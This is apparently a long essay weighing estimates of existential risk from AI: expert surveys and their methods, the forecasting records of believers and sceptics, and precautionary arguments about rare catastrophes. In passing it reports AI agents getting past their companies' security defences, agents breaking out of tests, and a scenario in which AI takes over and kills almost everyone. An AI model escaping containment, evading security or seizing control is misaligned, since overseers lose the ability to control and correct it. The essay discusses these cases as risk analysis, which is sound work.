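A much larger group of insiders, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July open letter that Jakub Pachocki supported. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. The letter shows that this concern is common inside the companies, but not what share of employees hold it, because a petition records only the people who agree.

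The highest estimates come from people who work on AI risk. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median of 25%, five times the AI Impacts figure, and the lowest answer was 5%. People rarely choose to work on a danger they think is negligible, so this result reflects opinion among AI safety leaders, not AI researchers in general. Respondents also differed in what they meant by disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that such a future might not be bad.

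*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% of respondents preferred slower progress and 39% preferred faster. Opinion may well have shifted after a year of rapid progress and serious incidents. But AI Impacts asked what speed of global progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, which is different from asking whether they favour a slowdown. Without the newer survey's sample and exact wording, nobody can tell how much of the difference is a real change in opinion.

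### The quarrel over method

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly objected to questions that required respondents to assume that machines would eventually be able to outperform people at every task.

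This is true of the question about five outcomes but not of the three questions about extinction. The assumption does not explain the high figures, because the answers were similar without it. Under the assumption, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with between 41% and 51% in the extinction questions. Dietterich also doubts that most respondents did a careful risk analysis, and this complaint is harder to answer because AI Impacts did not ask them to justify their numbers.

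Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He objected that the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction, what it would be able to do or when. Grace accepts part of this, writing in the *FAQ* that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and that the share may be low. Headlines about a 5% chance that AI will "wipe out humanity" are therefore stronger than the answers support.

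Critics also worry about who answered. Margaret Mitchell, who did not reply to her invitation, told Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and that junior people were probably more likely to respond because they get less email. Seniority had little effect on respondents' estimates of extremely bad outcomes. Her criticism about the conferences is fair, because researchers who publish there might rank the dangers differently.

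The bigger problem is that 85% of the invited researchers did not take part. Of those who did, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Without assumptions about the rest, one can conclude only that at least about 9% of everyone invited held that view (0.58 × 0.15).

Grace gives several reasons to think the researchers who did not respond were not very different from those who did. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid people to take part, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Women were less likely to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. People with first degrees from Asia were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher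 estimates of the danger. A large bias towards alarm is therefore unlikely, though only answers from those who did not respond could rule it out.

Grace also points out that the London survey had a response rate of about 4%, and that the team does not appear to have reported any effort to measure the resulting bias. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. Their 3.4% figure deserves at least as much caution as the 5% figure.

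Some researchers suspect that funding influenced the AI Impacts questions, because it came partly from Open Philanthropy, which has supported work on existential risk from AI. Grace replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any funder, and that much of the survey's funding was paid to respondents to reduce bias. The funding is a good reason to check the survey, and anyone can do so using the questions and anonymised data that AI Impacts has published.

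O'Donovan and colleagues, the London team, make the more basic argument that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as though they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, they write that the value of researchers' views lies "not in their predictive power" but in what they reveal about how people close to the technology see its risks.

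Grace's first reply is that people used to say nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, which would have been a strong reason for the public to relax. Her surveys show that this is false, even if every respondent is a poor forecaster. Her second reply is that governments cannot avoid guessing about the future, since decisions to hurry or regulate AI both depend on guesses about benefits and harms. This is a good argument for making forecasts openly, but it does not show that AI researchers are the right people to make them.

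The criticism that disagreement is hidden applies more to the headlines than to the survey, because Grace and colleagues publish the spread of answers and stress how wide it is. Asking people for their single greatest worry also leaves out information, because it does not show what they think of the dangers they did not name.

### Expertise in building AI and skill in forecasting it

Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and their data contain good evidence for this. They asked half the respondents when machines would have a given chance of outperforming people at every task, and the other half how likely this was by a given year. The first group put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away.

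A larger inconsistency appeared when AI Impacts asked about occupations instead of tasks. Respondents gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the same chance for every occupation at 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Respondents also expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems, yet by 2026 it was already doing original mathematics.

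The estimates of extinction may be even more fragile. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower when they first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning. Grace doubts that AI researchers who answer 5% mean something like one in a million, because they could have entered 0% or 1%. That is reasonable, but repeating the experiment with AI researchers would provide better evidence.

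Asking thousands of people helps only with errors that differ from person to person. Suppose each person's forecast has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the average of n forecasts is then

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the researchers' errors are independent (ρ = 0), the average of 2,778 forecasts is about 53 times more accurate than a single one. If their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, perhaps because they read the same papers and follow the same news, the average is less than twice as accurate, however many people take part. A very large survey can therefore measure precisely what researchers believe and still be far from the truth about AI.

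Only a record of past predictions can show whether researchers forecast well, and building one requires questions with clear outcomes and dates. The Forecasting Research Institute now puts such questions repeatedly to a panel of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel considered the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population, a much more definite event than "severe disempowerment".

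## How the predictions of believers and sceptics have turned out

People who expected rapid progress have lately predicted AI's capabilities more accurately than people who doubted it. But both camps have made confident mistakes, and nobody has yet been able to test a prediction that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The fairest way to compare the two camps is to use forecasts that gave a probability or a date before anyone knew the outcome.

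### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people who had already shown unusual skill at short-term prediction. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%.

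Three other AI tests produced the same pattern. Across all four, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and the experts gave them 24.6%, so both groups thought the results unlikely.

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, which covered subjects such as renewable energy and bioweapons as well as AI. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change. That rule works well for most subjects, which may be why good general forecasters did badly on AI.

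Superforecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it too. AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd thinks anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have forecast progress pretty well. His own forecast was too cautious. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

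### Claims that progress was about to stall

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay in Nautilus called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". ChatGPT came out eight months later. In November 2024 he said that large language models had reached a point of diminishing returns, but the faster progress that began that year has continued.

Marcus had a point about one method, making training runs larger. The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, estimated in early 2026 that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. But companies found other ways to improve their models, including training them to reason for longer. It is much safer to predict that one method will stop producing gains than that the whole field will stall.

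Mathematics has been the hardest subject for forecasters. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, cited by Todd, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Williams notes that others have independently verified the proof.

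The researchers were wrong by 28 years. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who foresaw such progress, and Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Even people who expect AI to advance quickly underestimated its progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. A few months later she thought this prediction had clearly been wrong, but she found the case more ambiguous when she looked into it, as she explains in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

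These proofs refute forecasts that AI would not soon be able to do such work, but they are consistent with the normal technology view, under which AI's abilities will keep improving.

### Missed dates for human-level AI

In 1958 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years for one to beat the reigning champion. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 the best-known commercial AI systems applied hand-written rules to narrow problems. Marvin Minsky's optimistic prediction of 1970 also failed.

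Such failures are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. Müller and Bostrom (2016) observe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that predictions tend to put it around 25 years away, whenever they are made. But the field has not always been optimistic. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years since the Dartmouth workshop, 41% of those who voted said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

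Müller and Bostrom surveyed 170 experts in 2012 and 2013. Their median answers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person by 2022, and a 50% chance by 2040. No machine could do this in 2022, but that doesn't show the forecast was wrong, because a 10% chance meant it probably wouldn't happen by then.

The outcomes of several recent predictions are clearer. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, had ruled on five prominent predictions by September 2026 and judged four of them wrong. These were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by then.

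Some of these predictions missed by much more than others. Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's new code by May 2026, so Amodei was off by months at his own company. Radiologists are still at work five years after the date Hinton gave. His mistake supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a machine can do well at a task without replacing the person whose job includes it.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

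The best-known success on the believers' side is "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story that Kokotajlo published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He predicted that developers would turn programs that predict text into chatbots, then let the chatbots write notes to themselves before answering (now called chain of thought), and then combine several models that check one another's work (now called agents). He also wrote that by 2025 companies would care less about making models bigger than about letting them work for longer.

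*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scored 35 of his predictions for 2022 to 2024. It judged 19 completely right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. He was less accurate about later years, with seven out of nine predictions completely right for 2022 but only seven out of 16 for 2024. His technical predictions were more accurate than those about society, and when he was wrong about AI's abilities, he tended to underestimate them.

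The scorer spent only about an hour on the verdicts, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after consulting Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Someone else might well have scored the predictions differently. But many of the successes are not a matter of opinion, because hardly anyone in 2021 was describing agents or expecting chatbots to recoup their training costs by 2023.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo about the mistakes in his predictions. Kokotajlo had expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate systems for different political groups, which did not happen. He was also wrong that new chip factories would end the shortage of AI chips by 2024. He underestimated chatbot use, expecting only hundreds of millions of people to be talking regularly to chatbots by 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing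 AI 2027* adds that American limits on chip exports to China came in 2022, two years earlier than he had predicted.

### AI 2027 against events

In Kokotajlo's second scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), AI takes over programming early in 2027 and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. This is the scenario whose bleaker ending Pinker attacked. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and each later year less considers 2027 the most likely year but still thinks AGI will probably come after it.

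The AI Futures Project has graded its own predictions three times. In February 2026 its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure depends on how one combines the measures, and a simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%. The project had expected AI to score 85% on a standard test of repairing software by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

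By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Some of the scenario's political predictions had not come true. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 and makes acquiring computing power a priority, but the update reported no sign of this. The scenario also has the leading American company becoming secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. According to the update, the leading companies probably did not deserve such a high security rating, because their own AI agents could get past their defences.

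The third assessment was a surprise. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's November report on Anthropic implied AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level the scenario does not reach until five months later. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this a chance of under 4%. They now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define such a researcher as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

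This supports the scenario, but only on one measure, and METR's estimate has a wide margin of error. It also shows that the group's model was wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about the new forecast too.

Kokotajlo has moved his estimates both earlier and later. The table draws on the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the post by Lifland and colleagues.

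| Date of forecast | What he was forecasting | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| Early 2026 | AI a company would keep in preference to its programmers | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

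In January 2026, newspapers treated the later dates as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quoted Kokotajlo as saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, but also that his group's forecasts had been later than 2027 from the start. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but estimates that move by two years and back again in under two years should not give much confidence in a particular date.

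The scenario's boldest claims are about 2027, so nobody can check them yet. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year, while the researcher Ege Erdil sees only about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has interviewed many leading AI researchers, argued for much of 2025 and 2026 that AI was less useful than its test scores suggested because it couldn't learn on the job. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. That November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

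His main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 models won gold at the olympiad, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is very little evidence that AI can ask profound new questions, but replies that AI solved the Millennium problem without that ability.

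Patel thinks AI research will suit machines even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a proof that teaches them nothing disappoints them. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a new training method produces a better model, and it can find out by trying the method. A system that keeps testing ideas from neighbouring fields could therefore achieve a lot without inventing a new theory.

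The comparison is weaker where feedback is slow. A computer can check a formal proof cheaply, but testing a training method at full size can take weeks and cost millions of dollars. Agents must also interpret their results well, and those in Kirgis and colleagues' study did not. The year's evidence was strong enough to persuade Patel, a well-informed doubter, but his reversal does not independently confirm the forecast, because he was responding to the same METR report and mathematical results as everybody else.

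### How people choose which predictions to remember

Anyone can make either side look foolish by choosing examples, and the best-known examples are subject to selection bias. Simon and Marcus are famous partly because they were so wrong, and people reread Kokotajlo's 2021 story because so much of it came true.

Suppose 200 people each write a scenario, and each has a 1% chance of doing as well as Kokotajlo through luck alone. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. So a single impressive scenario, picked out once the outcome is known, is weaker evidence of skill than it seems.

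A better way to tell skill from luck is to choose a forecaster before the predictions come due. AI 2027 nearly meets this standard, because it was famous before most of its predictions could be checked. So far it has been roughly right about the direction of progress, though for most of the period progress was a little slower than it predicted. This record makes luck a less convincing explanation for the accuracy of the 2021 scenario. However, its authors chose what to measure and graded the predictions themselves.

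The same problem affects the case against believers. AI Forecast Ledger collects "the loudest public predictions", so its score of one success in five is weak evidence about people who make careful predictions. The 2.3% olympiad forecast is likewise the most striking of 38 results.

Complete sets of forecasts usually give less dramatic results than single forecasts. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and concluded that as a group they had got the pace of progress "just right". A similar group can still do badly on a single question, as in the later survey whose forecast for a great mathematical proof by AI was 2054.

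### Abilities, effects on society, and catastrophe

Forecasts of what AI can do have mostly been too low, particularly those by sceptics and generalists. But believers overestimated how well AI would score on some tests in 2025, and Cotra found, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, that her own forecasts had been somewhat too optimistic. AI then progressed faster in 2026 than almost anybody had predicted.

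The record on economic and social effects is mixed. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than even believers expected. AI 2027 predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's figure was about $65 billion, according to Todd. But as most forecasters predicted, there has been no large effect on GDP or employment, and the feared wave of political propaganda has been smaller than Kokotajlo expected. An older Open Philanthropy analysis of a forecasting tournament with prize money similarly found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and, to a lesser extent, overestimated economic indicators.

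The lack of an economic upheaval fits the normal technology view, but it does not refute the view that one will come only after AI has automated its own research. The two views lead to different predictions about the economy after that point.

Predictions of existential catastrophe are untested. How much each year of survival counts against people who fear AI depends on when they expected the danger. In AI 2027, as Pinker points out, the machines kill almost everyone in mid-2030. Suppose a believer gave a 20% chance of catastrophe this century and a 1% chance before the end of 2026, while a sceptic gave practically zero for both. The believer thought survival until now was 99% likely, and the sceptic thought it was practically certain. Someone who first gave each of them a 50% chance of being right should now give the believer 49.7%. A believer who had expected disaster by 2025 would have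 lost much more credibility.

### How far a good record carries over

The 2022 tournament offers the most direct evidence on whether success at one kind of forecast carries over to another. Its organisers also asked about the whole century, and the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, compared with 6% for the median expert, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. Sarma and colleagues see a similar problem in forecasts of AGI, where too few questions have been settled to show whose probabilities to trust.

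When Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his 2021 scenario should raise her confidence in AI 2027, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." AI 2027 covers a shorter time but involves more technological leaps, including an intelligence explosion, which nobody has seen before.

A record of predicting AI's abilities is relevant to part of the risk. Suppose a sceptic gives a 10% chance that AI capable of overpowering humanity will exist by 2040, and a 5% chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe. The combined risk is 0.5%. If the events of 2026 lead the sceptic to raise the first figure to 50%, the risk becomes 2.5%, five times as high. The second figure can stay the same, because a correct forecast about mathematics is not evidence that machines will turn against people or that safeguards will fail.

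The two figures are partly linked, since faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. Sceptics who doubted the danger mainly because they thought powerful AI was far away should therefore change their minds more than those who, like LeCun, think such machines would be controllable. Believers have earned some trust about the speed of progress, but they still need other evidence that the machines would be dangerous.

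The tournament's next questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The organisers hope to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views about extinction from those who do not.

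## Whether a small chance of catastrophe is reason enough to act

Someone can think AI will almost certainly never cause a catastrophe and still want governments to guard against one. The usual reason is the precautionary argument, which holds that a severe and irreversible outcome warrants action even if it is improbable. The argument starts from the sceptics' low estimates, so it could succeed even if they are probably right. Whether it does depends on how much harm a catastrophe would do, how sure anyone can be that the risk is low, and whether people could recover from a mistake.

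### Probability times harm

The expected loss from a risk is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that AI kills everyone alive, about 8 billion people, the expected loss is 8,000 deaths. The actual death toll would be either zero or 8 billion, but the average lets people compare a rare disaster with common ones. Some philosophers think catastrophes deserve more weight than their expected loss. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) note in *Probing the Improbable* that on either view a risk is at least as bad as its expected loss.

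The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His benchmark is commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He treats this as a very crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from AI that threatens humanity.

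The comparison is loose because it sets the risk of a single flight against a risk everyone faces at once. Comparing expected deaths is fairer. If each accident killed 150 people, flying would kill 450 people a year, and an annual extinction risk from AI of about one in 18 million would lead to the same number of expected deaths. Price's limit is therefore about right if we want AI to be as safe as flying. We might accept more risk from AI if it brought much greater benefits.

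Price also discusses the space shuttle Challenger. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle, but engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman the chance was about 1 in 100. The day before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the seals for the booster rockets warned that cold weather could make them fail. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and all seven crew members died. The case for heeding warnings was clearer than it is with AI, because those engineers had designed the part they were worried about. But the example shows that an official estimate of a risk can be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

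### The chance that the sceptic's argument is wrong

Such errors matter most when the estimate is very low. Ord and colleagues point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the expert's argument is sound. To get the overall probability, one must also allow for a flaw in the argument. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

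Here P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it is not. In the paper's example, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is unsound, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

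Now take a sceptic who has an argument that people will always be able to control AI. If the argument is sound, the risk of catastrophe is one in a million. The sceptic is 95% sure of it, and thinks the risk would be 5% if it turned out to be wrong (the same figure as the median in AI Impacts' survey). The overall risk is

0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0025,

or 0.25%. That is one chance in 400, with an expected loss of 20 million lives. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Refining the argument until it gave a risk of one in a billion would hardly change the total, whereas finding good reasons to be 99% sure of it would cut the total to about a fifth.

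Even careful arguments about safety can contain mistakes. Before the RHIC particle collider began work at Brookhaven, physicists studied whether it might turn the Earth into an exotic substance called strange matter. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap. The analysis had treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived.

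Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year. The episode shows that experts can miss a flaw in a high-stakes argument, and that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The formula therefore needs a separate estimate of the danger if the argument fails.

Other mistakes did cause harm. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. They had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew.

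Some experts give probabilities far lower than any argument could support. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who had co-written a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on global catastrophes. His physics may well have been right, but the chance that he had overlooked something was certainly greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

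Arguments about the future of AI are much less rigorous than arguments about colliders, because they depend on disputed claims about intelligence, business and politics. Dan Williams, who leans towards scepticism, knows of no conclusive argument against the believers. So 95% confidence in any one sceptical argument seems too high.

A sceptic's best reply is to offer several independent arguments. If two arguments each have a 95% chance of being sound, and either would be enough, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. If the risk of catastrophe would then be 5%, the total risk is about one in 8,000. Mangano's study of the Large Hadron Collider took this approach. It argued that any tiny black holes would decay almost at once. If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have shown that charged ones are harmless. Even if both arguments failed,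 any black hole able to swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

AI sceptics have several arguments too, including that adoption will be slow and that machines will not want to dominate. But these arguments are not fully independent, since an AI that improved itself quickly and had goals nobody intended would undermine both. Sceptics also lack evidence comparable to the surviving stars, because nobody has observed other civilisations building superintelligence and coming to no harm.

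The same formula that raises very low estimates of the risk should also lower believers' very high ones. Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of doom at 99%. If he were 80% sure of the argument behind that figure, and thought the risk would be 5% if it were wrong, his overall estimate should be about 80%.

Ord and colleagues accept that their own reasoning could be mistaken. Even if there were a 90% chance that we should take the sceptic's estimate of one in a million at face value, the remaining 10% chance of a 0.25% risk would leave an overall risk of about 0.025%, or one in 4,000.

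### Mistakes that nobody can learn from

Two risks with the same expected loss can call for different treatment if people can recover from only one of them. Aviation became safe because people learned from crashes. It may be sensible to try a new drug and see, because doctors can stop prescribing it if it harms people. But nobody could learn from an extinction, and a permanent loss of control over AI is by definition one that people could not correct.

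*The Economics of p(doom)* concludes from this that developers must get the goals of the first AI able to take over right on the first attempt. That is true for that AI, but problems in weaker systems can still give some warning. Ord and colleagues recommend checking estimates of the chance of a great disaster against smaller, more common disasters that should have the same causes. For AI, these might include agents breaking out of tests.

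The fact that a catastrophe can't be undone favours caution most clearly when waiting would teach us something. A government that delays a dangerous project for two years can still approve it later, using what researchers have learned in the meantime. If they would learn nothing, the delay only postpones the same risk. Delay also does irreversible harm, because some people will die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure.

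In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio wrote that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, but that regulators and treaties take years, if not decades, to establish. A country that waits for proof of danger before setting them up may have nobody with the power to act when the proof arrives.

In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) traces his concern about AI to a taxi ride in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, who thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from cancer or heart disease. Price had seen no strong case for being so pessimistic. But he also saw "no compelling grounds for confidence" that people would come through the arrival of more intelligent machines in reasonable shape, and he thought that was enough to justify concern. He considers several reassuring arguments and asks whether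 readers would bet their grandchildren's lives on them.

He borrows Tallinn's comparison with seat belts, which people wear even though a crash is unlikely and a belt occasionally makes an injury worse. The comparison shows that a precaution can be sensible without being certain to help. It is less useful for judging expensive precautions, because a seat belt costs its wearer almost nothing.

### Whether ignorance counts as safety

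The economist Tyler Cowen draws a different lesson from our ignorance. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he writes that nobody at the beginning of printing foresaw what it would bring, from the scientific revolution to the works of Lenin and Hitler. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, under which every specific scenario, including extinction, is fairly unlikely. He also thinks that people who think about AI for long enough talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to imagine than a complicated world that keeps working. He still supports research on making AI safe, and has funded some.

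In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander accuses Cowen of arguing that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. People would have no idea what it was going to do, but that wouldn't reassure them.

Alexander considers three ways Cowen might be arguing that our ignorance should reassure us. The first is that past inventions have not wiped out humanity, so a new one probably won't either. But one could also say that each more intelligent human species replaced the one before it, which suggests the opposite. The second is that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. But anyone can list dozens of harmless things the aliens might want without making the starship any safer. The third is that we should ignore a danger until somebody proves it.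 Alexander compares this to saying, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, that there was no evidence the virus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander is right that ignorance cannot justify a low estimate of the risk, but it cannot justify a high one either. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This has the same fault he finds in counting scenarios, which is that the answer depends on how the possibilities are divided. If the possibilities are that AI kills everyone or does not, the probability of extinction is 50%. If they are that AI kills everyone, some people or nobody, it is a third. A person who knows nothing about AI has no basis for any particular estimate, including one in a million.

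Cowen's better argument is that nobody is offering a safe alternative. He thinks that the unusual stability of recent decades is ending anyway, that AI could help with other threats to humanity, and that if Americans wait, China may build it instead. These are reasons to compare the dangers of going ahead with the dangers of holding back. But Cowen also expects the good effects of AI to outweigh the bad considerably, which is hard to reconcile with his radical agnosticism, the view that nobody can foresee the consequences of AI.

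In a podcast episode that May, EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argued that people who fear AI must make a more convincing case. He also argued that they are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state because of a risk that is far from certain.

### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop this objection in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter in only three ways. The first is to use records of similar cases, as insurers do, but there are none for extinction caused by AI. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they combine physics with observations of thousands of small impacts to estimate how often huge asteroids strike, but no such theory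 exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting figures "feelings dressed up as numbers".

They point to how widely the estimates vary. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. Even after that, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure very close to zero.

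A forecaster's record does not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. Under one standard scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. A forecaster could therefore greatly exaggerate rare dangers and still have an excellent record.

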